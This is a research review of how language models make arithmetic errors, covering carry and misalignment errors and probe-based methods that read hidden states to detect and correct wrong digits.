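The size of the change in a digit is more informative, especially in sums with few operands. When a model adds two numbers, each carry is 0 or 1, so a wrong carry can change a digit by only one (counting 9 to 0 as a change of one). With more operands, carries can be larger, so a wrong carry can change a digit by more.

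| Operands | Largest carry from the units | Digit changes that a wrong carry can cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 to 3 |
| 7 | 6 | 1 to 6 |
| 15 | 13 | Any |

Large carry errors should still be rare. Suppose a model ignored the units column in seven-operand sums and always carried 3. With random digits, the carry would be wrong about 54% of the time, but off by only one in 88% of those cases. If the model instead misread a digit as a random other digit, the error would be off by one in only 22% of cases. Many errors of three or more would therefore be evidence against carry errors, even with seven operands.

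Errors are harder to interpret when a digit is off by one. If a model stores digits on a circle, noise will usually turn a digit into one of its neighbours, which looks like a wrong carry. But carry errors can't affect the units digit, and they should be most common when the lower columns almost produce another carry or only just produce one. Errors from noise should occur whatever the lower columns contain.

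### Comparing two numbers

Levy and Geva's other experiment avoids this problem because comparing numbers involves no carries. They asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers is larger, using pairs below 1000 that differ in only one digit, such as 121 and 171.

| Digit that differs | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 4,232 | 259 | 6% |
| Tens | 4,351 | 140 | 3% |
| Hundreds | 4,054 | 356 | 8% |

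These errors are strong evidence against the model comparing numbers using only noisy values. If noise made the model confuse 6% of the pairs that differ by 1 to 9, the model would almost never confuse numbers at least 10 apart. Instead, it made the most errors on pairs at least 100 apart.

Levy and Geva describe the errors as roughly equal across the three digits, but the differences are too large to be due to chance and don't fit the simplest version of a digit code. Misreading a hundreds digit can reverse any of these comparisons, while misreading a units digit can reverse only those in which the other digits match. If the model misread all digits equally often, pairs that differ in the units should therefore have the highest error rate and pairs that differ in the hundreds the lowest.

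The numbers' lengths may be part of the explanation. The 4,410 pairs in the hundreds row equals the sum of 3,600 pairs of three-digit numbers and 810 pairs of a two-digit and a three-digit number, such as 21 and 121. If Llama got 30% of these mixed pairs wrong, those errors would account for the whole gap between the hundreds and the tens. A preference for the number that comes first or last in the question would also cause errors, however far apart the numbers are.

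### Long sums of two numbers

Sums of two numbers are a better test of carrying. For *AI-rithmetic*, Bie and colleagues gave each model 10,000 such sums, with numbers of up to 100 digits. Misalignment and close carries explain most of the wrong answers from every model in the next table. These models all date from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Digits per token | Most common misalignment | Wrong answers explained |
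|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 1 digit | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Up to 3 | 3 digits | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | Up to 3 | 3 digits | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | Up to 3 | – | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 1 digit | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 1 digit | 55.6% |

In a misalignment error, the model adds the right digits in the wrong columns. The correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011. If the model shifts the second number one place to the right, it calculates 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues tried every shift of up to ten places in either direction and counted an error as misalignment if at least the first six digits of the answer matched those of a shifted sum. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

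The test is also strict because it counts only misalignments that begin at the first digit. If a model lined up the first 20 digits correctly and then skipped one, the test would not count the error as a misalignment. Some of the unexplained errors, which make up over a third of GPT-5's errors, may therefore be misalignments too. Others are runaway answers, which are at least 50% longer than the correct one.

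The sizes of the shifts suggest that models lose track of whole tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shift a number by three digits, while the Gemini and Gemma models, which read one digit per token, usually shift it by one. Nearly all the shifts are in the direction that would be right if the first number were longer. Bie and colleagues suggest this is because people usually write the longer number first. GPT-5 is the exception and shifts numbers in both directions.

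GPT-5's accuracy is also noticeably higher when the numbers' length is a multiple of three, so that every token holds exactly three digits. Misalignment errors in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 follow the same three-digit cycle, but those in the single-digit models do not. The problem that Singh and Strouse found in GPT-3.5 can't explain this cycle, because an answer one digit longer than the addends shifts the groups at any length. The shorter token at the end of a number is a more likely explanation. But the single-digit models made more misalignment errors overall, so uneven tokens are not the basic cause of these errors.

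### Carry errors and misread digits

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes are close carry errors, in which the first wrong digit is off by one and the next column adds up to 9 or 10. These errors usually leave the rest of the answer nearly intact, whereas a misalignment changes most of it.

Misread digits can't easily explain this pattern. A misread digit can produce what looks like a close carry error, but only when the misread column adds up to 9 or 10. For example, a model that reads the 4 in 147 + 252 as a 5 would answer 409 instead of 399. If digits slipped to a neighbouring value at random, fewer than one in five of the resulting errors would look like close carry errors, even counting coincidences. In the models' answers, close carry errors were much more common than any other combination of a wrong digit and a neighbouring column sum. This is good evidence that, at least in sums of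 two long numbers, models mishandle carries more often than they misread digits. It doesn't show the same for Llama 3 8B's seven-operand sums.

It also doesn't show how the models work out the carry. Bie and colleagues include the incoming carry in their column sums (in 199 + 199, the middle column counts as 19, not 18), so answering 302 for 147 + 255 and answering 300 for 150 + 250 both count as close carry errors. A model that looks only one digit ahead would have to guess in the first sum but not in the second. The noisy rounding described in *The Shape of Addition* could cause either error. Because the published counts combine the two cases, they fit both explanations.

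### Do errors occur independently?

Bie and colleagues propose that a model gets each close carry wrong independently with probability $p$. If so, it gets a sum with $n$ close carries right with probability $(1-p)^n$, and it makes its first error after exactly $i$ correct close carries with probability $p(1-p)^i$. About a fifth of all columns are close carries, so a 75-digit sum has around 15. If $p$ were 2%, the model would get 74% of such sums right.

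The researchers chose $p$ to match each model's accuracy on problems with 15 close carries, so that match doesn't test the formula. They instead tested whether the formula predicted where the first errors occurred, and it largely did. A further test would use the same $p$ to predict accuracy on problems with 5 or 30 close carries.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, reject a similar formula, in which each digit of the answer is wrong independently with probability $r$. They report that it fits poorly and propose that small errors in attention build up over the whole problem instead. The model gives a wrong answer when the largest accumulated error passes a threshold. If $c$ is the length of the numbers, accuracy is

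$$a = \frac{\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\, \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2}\right)},$$

where $\gamma$ is the incomplete gamma function, $r$ is now a noise rate, and $q$ is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. For $q = 2$, this simplifies to $1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$. The next table compares the two formulas when both give 50% accuracy at 50 digits.

| Digits | Independent errors | Accumulated errors, $q = 2$ |
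|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87% | 100% |
| 25 | 71% | 94% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 25% | 16% |

When errors accumulate, accuracy stays almost perfect for short numbers and then drops quickly as the numbers get longer. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, letting the models reason before answering. It described ordinary addition well for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Gemini 2.5 Pro uses different methods for different lengths, because the formula did fit when they told the model to split the numbers into lists of digits and write out every step.

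Misaligning digits may also explain the failure, since it caused most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors in *AI-rithmetic*. Listing the digits should make them easier to line up. Raju and Netrapalli found a similar benefit in multiplication when they had Gemini 2.5 Flash treat the numbers as polynomials, which labels each digit with its place. Flash then did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

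The two papers may be compatible. Bie and colleagues tested independence only on problems that a model got right or got wrong through a close carry error. Misalignment can ruin a whole answer, so overall accuracy may not follow the formula for independent errors even if carry errors are independent.

### Errors that keep a digit odd or even

When Qwen3.5-2B gets the tens digit of a product wrong, the wrong digit has the same parity as the correct one nearly 93% of the time. Random wrong digits would match in parity 44% of the time, since four of the nine possible wrong digits do. Off-by-one carries and slips to a neighbouring digit don't explain this pattern, because both would change the parity.

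Bolton and colleagues tested four other small models on the same 16,991 problems.

| Model | Wrong tens digits that stay odd or even | Correct products |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

Only the Qwen models show the pattern. Reading one digit per token does not fully explain it, because Gemma also does that, and putting spaces between the digits did not produce the pattern in Llama. Low accuracy may hide the pattern in the Llama and Gemma models, which may be close to guessing on the harder products. But Qwen3.5-2B got only 26.5% of the products of two three-digit numbers right, and 91% of its wrong hundreds digits were still odd or even to match the correct digit.

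These errors suggest that Qwen3.5-2B determines a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself. Overlapping periodic features could cause this. If the units digit is right and the tens digit is wrong by an even amount, the answer is off by a multiple of 20, so a feature with period 20, like the one Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B, would still be correct. Nobody has yet looked for such a feature in Qwen3.5-2B or edited it to see whether these errors change.

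Qwen3.5-2B's wrong products were off by only 1.1% on average, so an answer can have scattered digit errors and still be close to the correct value.

### What newer models get wrong

No published study appears to have repeated the long-addition tests on models from late 2026, with or without tools. In *AI-rithmetic*, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code was far more accurate than the others. It made some errors when it didn't use the tool or copied the result incorrectly.

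The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) includes new tests and covers several models from earlier in 2026. The tests include fractions, decimals and scientific notation as well as whole numbers, so the scores don't measure addition alone.

| Model | Usual lengths | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5% | 63.4% |
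| Gemini 3, extended reasoning | 86.4% | 85.0% |

Extended reasoning helped Gemini 3 with longer numbers but used about 21 times as many tokens. GPT-5.4 got 65.2% of the digits right on the longer numbers. If that average counts correct answers as 100%, its wrong answers had about 42% of their digits right.

Results for multiplication have improved too. *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test of multiplying numbers with up to nine digits, reports scores of 35 out of 35 for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 in June 2026. In the May 2025 test, no model was marked correct on the hardest problem, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, but the answer key used a rounded value, so the test could have marked a correct answer wrong.

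The newest figures come from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of simple tasks that earlier models sometimes failed. The models had no tools. A task counts as reliably solved only if a model answers four versions of it correctly four times each. On the 40 mathematical and symbolic tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3%, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon 97.5%, and Claude Fable 5.2 83.3%. Only three of these tasks are basic arithmetic, and the rest include sorting lists and editing strings.

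With less written reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the same 40 tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases in which a model, usually one of the smallest, failed to carry out a simple text procedure. In 42 of them, the model worked out the right result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

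## Detecting and correcting wrong digits from the hidden state

Suppose a model starts its answer to 147 + 255 with a 3 instead of a 4. A researcher can train two probes on the hidden state just before the first answer digit, one to predict the digit the model writes and the other to predict the correct digit. If the second probe outputs 4, and this sum was not in its training set, then the state contains enough information for a simple function to find the correct digit, even though the model's output step turned the same state into a 3. This doesn't show that the model had worked out the 4 and then failed to write it.

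### Two probes for one hidden state

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan ran this experiment in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (July 2025). They gave the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B sums of two three-digit numbers with a total below 1000, and probed the hidden state at the equals sign. Their probes predicted only the hundreds digit, because that is the digit the model most often gets wrong. The model got 3,329 of 319,972 sums wrong (1.04%). All but one of these answers had a wrong hundreds digit, while 66% had a wrong tens digit and 16% a wrong units digit. This fits the trouble with carries described earlier.

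The researchers selected 800 sums for the probes, about half of which the model got wrong, and held back 30% for testing. Circular probes, logistic regression and a small MLP all predicted the model's output digit with about 92% accuracy in the last four or five layers. When the researchers trained them to predict the correct digit instead, accuracy was again above 90%. A probe that always predicted the model's digit would have scored about 50%, so the probes must have predicted the correct digit in at least 80% of the sums that the model got wrong.

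A linear probe that placed the digits along a line and rounded to the nearest digit failed in every layer. Sun and colleagues take the contrast with the circular probe as support for a circular arrangement of digits. That inference is weak, because a linear map can usually order ten well-separated clusters along a line. The linear probe may have fitted badly because it had only 560 training examples.

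The researchers then built five error detectors. The simplest flags an error when the probe for the written digit and the probe for the correct digit disagree. Another is a single MLP trained to predict directly whether the model is right. Most detectors were over 90% accurate, and some reached about 95%. Results were similar for Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, for subtraction, and for numbers of up to five digits.

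### Hard sums and false alarms

The detectors would be much less useful on ordinary sums, where errors are rare. If a detector is 95% accurate on both right and wrong answers, then in 10,000 random sums it would flag about 99 of the 104 errors but also about 495 correct answers, so five out of six flags would be false.

The way the sums were selected also makes detection easier. Gemma gets 99% of sums right, so a random correct answer usually comes from an easy sum, while the wrong answers come mostly from hard ones. A detector could do well by recognising hard sums, even if it couldn't tell whether the model had solved them. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports this problem for longer reasoning tasks. Early in the reasoning, hidden states barely improved predictions of correctness across questions once the baseline included each question's difficulty,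 although they could still separate a right from a wrong answer to the same question.

The probability a model assigns to its answer can also help detect errors, and it takes little compute to obtain. Kadlčík and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 1B and OLMo 2 1B tend to assign wrong answers a lower probability than right ones. Sun and colleagues did not compare their detectors with the output probabilities, so it isn't clear how much the hidden state adds beyond them.

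### Flagging steps in worked solutions

The same detectors also work on sums inside a longer solution. Sun and colleagues took addition problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, replaced the numbers with random three-digit ones, and had Gemma write each step as an equation. In one problem, Gemma wrote a total of 2,745 pounds of flour instead of 2,645. Detectors trained only on plain sums were about 85% accurate at telling correct steps from incorrect ones, nearly as accurate as detectors trained on the steps themselves.

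The detectors were less accurate when the model could write its reasoning freely. The best one was right 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The MLP probe still read the model's own digit with 85% accuracy, but the correct digit with only 69%. This drop matters because a detector would be most useful on free text. When the operands are plainly visible, a program can copy them and do the sum exactly.

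The researchers also used a detector to decide when to ask the model to retry a step. When it flagged a step, they added a message such as "That step looks suspicious. Let's re-do just this step:" and repeated the equation up to the equals sign. Out of 685 steps, the detector flagged 178 wrong ones and 22 correct ones. With the best message, the model corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%) and left all 22 correct steps unchanged. About half of the 685 steps were wrong, so the procedure fixed roughly 6% of all errors. A message stating that the step was definitely wrong did slightly worse and made one correct answer wrong.

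The main difficulty is therefore correcting the error, because the model that got the step wrong recalculates it from the same numbers. Small models may also be poor at checking sums. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that in models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, the attention heads that check a sum compare its digits superficially, before the higher layers have finished the calculation.

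### Reading the column sum and the carry separately

*The Shape of Addition* describes a way to correct digits without asking the model again. One probe reads the last digit of the column sum from the final layer, and another estimates the carry potential, the lower columns' contribution before rounding. If the readings are $\hat{r}$ and $\hat{\Phi}$, they imply the digit

$$\hat{s} = (\hat{r} + \lfloor \hat{\Phi} \rfloor) \bmod 10.$$

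If the model's digit disagrees with the readings, the method overrides it. Because the estimated potential $\hat{\Phi}$ is noisy, the method accepts any carry that results from rounding down a value within a tolerance $\delta$ of $\hat{\Phi}$.

Suppose the column sum is 3, the estimated potential is 1.96 and the model has written a 5. With no tolerance, the carry is 1 and the method changes the 5 to a 4. With a tolerance of 0.1, the method also accepts a carry of 2, so it keeps the 5. The tolerance prevents many false corrections, but it also leaves errors close to a threshold uncorrected, and most carry errors occur there.

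The researchers tested this on sums of three ten-digit numbers for Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, and three twelve-digit numbers for Qwen3-8B. The table gives the share of correct digits, followed by the share of completely correct answers. "Steering" adds the correct-digit probe's direction for its predicted digit to the hidden state, and "direct replacement" writes the probe's predicted digit.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3-8B |
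|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86.26% / 28.1% | 72.86% / 31.7% | 93.29% / 56.3% |
| Asking again | 79.90% / 26.1% | 71.41% / 32.1% | 88.06% / 53.6% |
| Steering | 88.27% / 28.2% | 82.10% / 30.1% | 94.70% / 57.7% |
| Direct replacement | 89.13% / 30.0% | 84.99% / 37.8% | 95.47% / 64.4% |
| Two probes, no tolerance | 87.27% / 23.2% | 85.86% / 34.7% | 91.87% / 43.9% |
| Two probes, tolerance 0.1 | 89.56% / 32.4% | 84.92% / 35.8% | 94.62% / 57.1% |

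The two-probe method raises Qwen3-4B's digit accuracy from 86.26% to 89.56%, but two thirds of the model's answers still contain an error. Without the tolerance, the method fixes more wrong digits but leaves fewer answers completely correct, because a single false correction makes the whole answer wrong. In the other two models, direct replacement gets more whole answers right. The paper prefers the two-probe method as a test of the model's internal consistency, arguing that direct replacement depends on outside supervision. But the researchers also supplied labels to train the two probes, namely the true column sums and carry potentials.

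Asking again lowered digit accuracy in all three models. In Qwen3-4B, it fixed only 0.08% of the wrong digits. The paper also reports that it preserved 99.98% of the correct ones, which is hard to reconcile with a fall in accuracy of more than six points. The researchers suggest that the vectors the model stored while processing the earlier text still influence it after the correction message.

The high scores on selected sums may overstate how well probes correct errors in the natural mixture of right and wrong digits. On that mixture, direct replacement fixed 32% of Qwen3-4B's wrong digits, 34% of Gemma's and 42% of Qwen3-8B's, though the models and problems also differ from those of Sun and colleagues.

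### Where the fault lies

For Qwen3-4B with no tolerance, the researchers replaced each reading in turn with its true value to find out which one causes the remaining errors.

| Column sum | Carry | Correct digits | Wrong digits fixed | Correct digits kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From probe | From probe | 86.7% | 42.3% | 93.9% |
| From probe | True | 96.0% | 69.3% | 99.0% |
| True | From probe | 90.5% | 65.4% | 94.6% |

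Supplying the true carry helps much more than supplying the true column sum. *The Shape of Addition* concludes that the noisy carry is the main bottleneck in the model's arithmetic.

The ablation measures how easily probes can read the column sum and the carry, not what happens in the model when one of them changes. With no tolerance, the method accepts only one digit and replaces any other digit with it, so the model's own digit has no effect on the result. The second row is therefore just the accuracy of the column-sum probe, and the third is the accuracy of the carry probe. Their product, 0.960 × 0.905, is 86.9%, almost exactly the accuracy with both probes.

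Most of the difference between the probes comes from digits that the model got right. On those digits, the column-sum probe was wrong 1% of the time and the carry probe 5.4%. On digits that the model got wrong, their error rates were similar, at 31% and 35%. The ablation therefore shows that the carry is harder to read in general, but it is weak evidence that the carry is what goes wrong when the model makes a mistake.

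Other evidence for a faulty carry is stronger. Most of the errors are off by one and occur where the carry potential is close to a whole number. The researchers also trained a probe to read the exact column sum, from 0 to 27, on equal numbers of correct and incorrect digits. It was 89% accurate, so it must have read the column sum correctly for at least 79% of the errors. However, the correction method doesn't seem especially good at fixing carry errors. At the fifth digit of the answer, it fixed 96 of 657 off-by-one errors (15%) and 12 of 48 other errors (25%).

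### Precise inputs and wrong answers

A model could also give a wrong answer because its input representation of an operand is imprecise. Kadlčík and colleagues tested this with the wave-based probes described earlier. They checked how often a wrong sum or difference involved a number whose embedding the probe had decoded incorrectly.

| Model | Wrong sums | Of these, with a misread number | Wrong differences | Of these, with a misread number |
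|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21% | 39.12% | 28.08% | 9.06% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12% | 21.34% | 0.36% | 29.51% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21% | 41.22% | 0.17% | 26.83% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.58% | 4.61% | 1.42% | 0.39% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.45% | 1.24% | 0.15% | 1.04% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.24% | 8.01% | 0.01% | 0.00% |

These shares mean little without knowing how many problems involve a misread number, which can be calculated for Llama 3.2 1B. The probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999, and the addition problems used numbers from 1 to 499, so 4 is the only misread number that can appear in them. It occurs in 0.4% of the addition problems but 4.6% of the errors, about eleven times its share of the problems. In subtraction, where 4, 977 and 999 can all occur, they appear in 0.6% of the problems and 0.4% of the errors, so there is no sign of an effect.

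The researchers then adjusted the embeddings of the four misread tokens until the probe could read them. Llama's error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% on additions involving those tokens, and from 8.5% to 7.7% on multiplications. This is evidence that an irregular embedding can cause errors, but it covers only four tokens, and the researchers did not report the effect of a random adjustment of the same size. At least 92% of the Llama models' wrong answers involve only operands whose embeddings the probe read correctly, so those errors must have some other cause.

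The problem could still arise if later layers distorted the operands. *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), the first version of a paper on universal number representations, reports little sign of this. The researchers trained a probe on all but one of a model's layers and tested it on the remaining one. In three models, the probe recovered numbers from unseen intermediate layers with 95% to 100% accuracy. The layers therefore use largely interchangeable representations, so researchers can also follow a result from one layer to the next.

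In Llama 3.2 3B, the value the probes read moved gradually towards the correct answer across the layers. The probes found the correct result somewhere inside the model for 56.8% of its wrong answers in subtraction, 26.3% in multiplication and 94.4% in division. The division figure may be inflated. Quotients of numbers below 1000 are often small, so if a match at any one layer counts, a probe that guesses small numbers at every layer will sometimes be right by chance.

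Štefánik and colleagues also looked for layers after which a correct result was no longer readable. In division, they counted this at layer 5 in over 10% of cases. Removing layer 5, 9 or 11 reduced division errors by 27% to 64%. For multiplication, removing one of the three layers they most suspected helped in only one case, where accuracy rose from 90.38% to 92.91%. These improvements don't establish that the removed layers had been overwriting correct results, because removing a layer changes the input to every later layer. They also note that the probes find very few correct results in the lower layers.

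### Does the probe read the answer or compute it?

The main objection to all these experiments is that the probe may do the arithmetic itself. The operands determine both the correct answer and every hidden state. *Before the Choice* (2026) therefore calls for comparing such probes with a baseline that reconstructs the answer from the inputs.

The usual control with random labels, which *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced, doesn't show whether a probe reads the sum from the hidden state or computes it from the operands. A probe that adds the operands would fail on random labels but could still be adding when trained on the real ones. Testing on unseen sums doesn't rule this out either, because a probe that adds would also get those right.

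Sun and colleagues tried a more specific control. At layer 5 of Gemma, MLP probes could read each digit of the two operands with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes for the correct answer worked well only in much deeper layers. If the probes were adding the operands, they should have been able to do so at layer 5. This is reasonable evidence that the probes don't do the whole calculation, but they could still be finishing it. By the later layers, the model may have worked out the column sums and an approximate carry, which would leave the probe with a much easier task. Sun and colleagues favour the modest interpretation that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the result.

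How much a probe can compute also depends on the digit. A logistic probe can find the hundreds digit of $a + b$ by giving each possible digit $h$ the score

$$z_h = h\left(a + b + \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - 50h(h+1).$$

The score for $h$ is higher than the score for $h - 1$ exactly when $a + b$ is at least $100h$, so the correct digit gets the highest score. The formula is linear in $a$ and $b$, so the probe needs only a direction in the hidden state that gives the two values accurately enough. For a total near 400, that means to within about one.

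A linear probe can't use this shortcut for the units digit. Even telling whether a sum is odd requires knowing whether exactly one operand is odd, which a linear classifier can't work out from the two operands separately. The linear probes on Llama 3.2 1B described earlier, and those of Baeumel and colleagues on Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, mostly failed to read the sum's units digit, which illustrates this limit. So a linear probe that finds a correct units or tens digit where the model writes a wrong one would be stronger evidence than the same result for the hundreds digit.

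*The Shape of Addition* reports that probes could read the correct digit in Qwen3-4B from about layer 24, but the model's own output step, applied to the same hidden states, could not until about layer 30. The paper's explanation is that the model has already found the digit but stores it in a form that the output step can't use yet. However, the trained probe may itself be doing some of the computation that the model does between those layers.

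Neither of the two error-correction papers includes an untrained model for comparison. This would be useful because even random layers can mix the inputs in ways that help a probe. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only the embeddings of small Transformers and left the layers at their random starting values, and the models could still learn decimal addition.

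Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, did make this comparison, on a task where the intermediate results are known. They trained ten-layer Transformers to find the digit at position $D$ when a number $N$ is written in base $B$:

$$y = \lfloor N / B^D \rfloor \bmod B.$$

For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, the answer is 15. The models were 99.83% accurate on unseen combinations of number and base. At the token for $D$, linear probes predicted the quotient $N/B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 0.96. A linear formula using only $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached 0.50, so the probes were not just picking up a simple correlation with the inputs. But the probes also did well on untrained networks, in some cases nearly as well as on trained ones.

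The researchers then tested what information passes from the token for $D$ to the output tokens by replacing it with information from another problem. If the other problem had a different $N$ or $B$, the answer never changed. If it had a different $D$, the model gave the other problem's answer 99.84% of the time. This route therefore carries the digit position and not the quotient, although a probe can read the quotient there. These are small models with one task, and they may combine the inputs in some other way closer to the output. Still, this is a clear case of a model not using an intermediate result that a probe can read.

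The objection is less serious for factual questions, because a small probe can't work out a fact from a question's wording. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that the correct answer is often decodable when a model gives a wrong one, even when the alternatives are of the same kind. Increasing the support for the correct answer recovered its first token in most failures for most of the models, but most of the full answers were still wrong. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar gap in a task with competing variables, where a probe on the final layer found the right value in 73.9% of the trials the model got wrong.

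The correct answer can't always be found in the hidden state, though. In one task in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), models had to add two numbers they recalled from memory. The correct sum was 10 to 16 times more likely to appear among the leading candidates in the hidden states when the model went on to answer correctly than when it answered incorrectly. In most failures on that task, the model seems never to have computed the correct sum.
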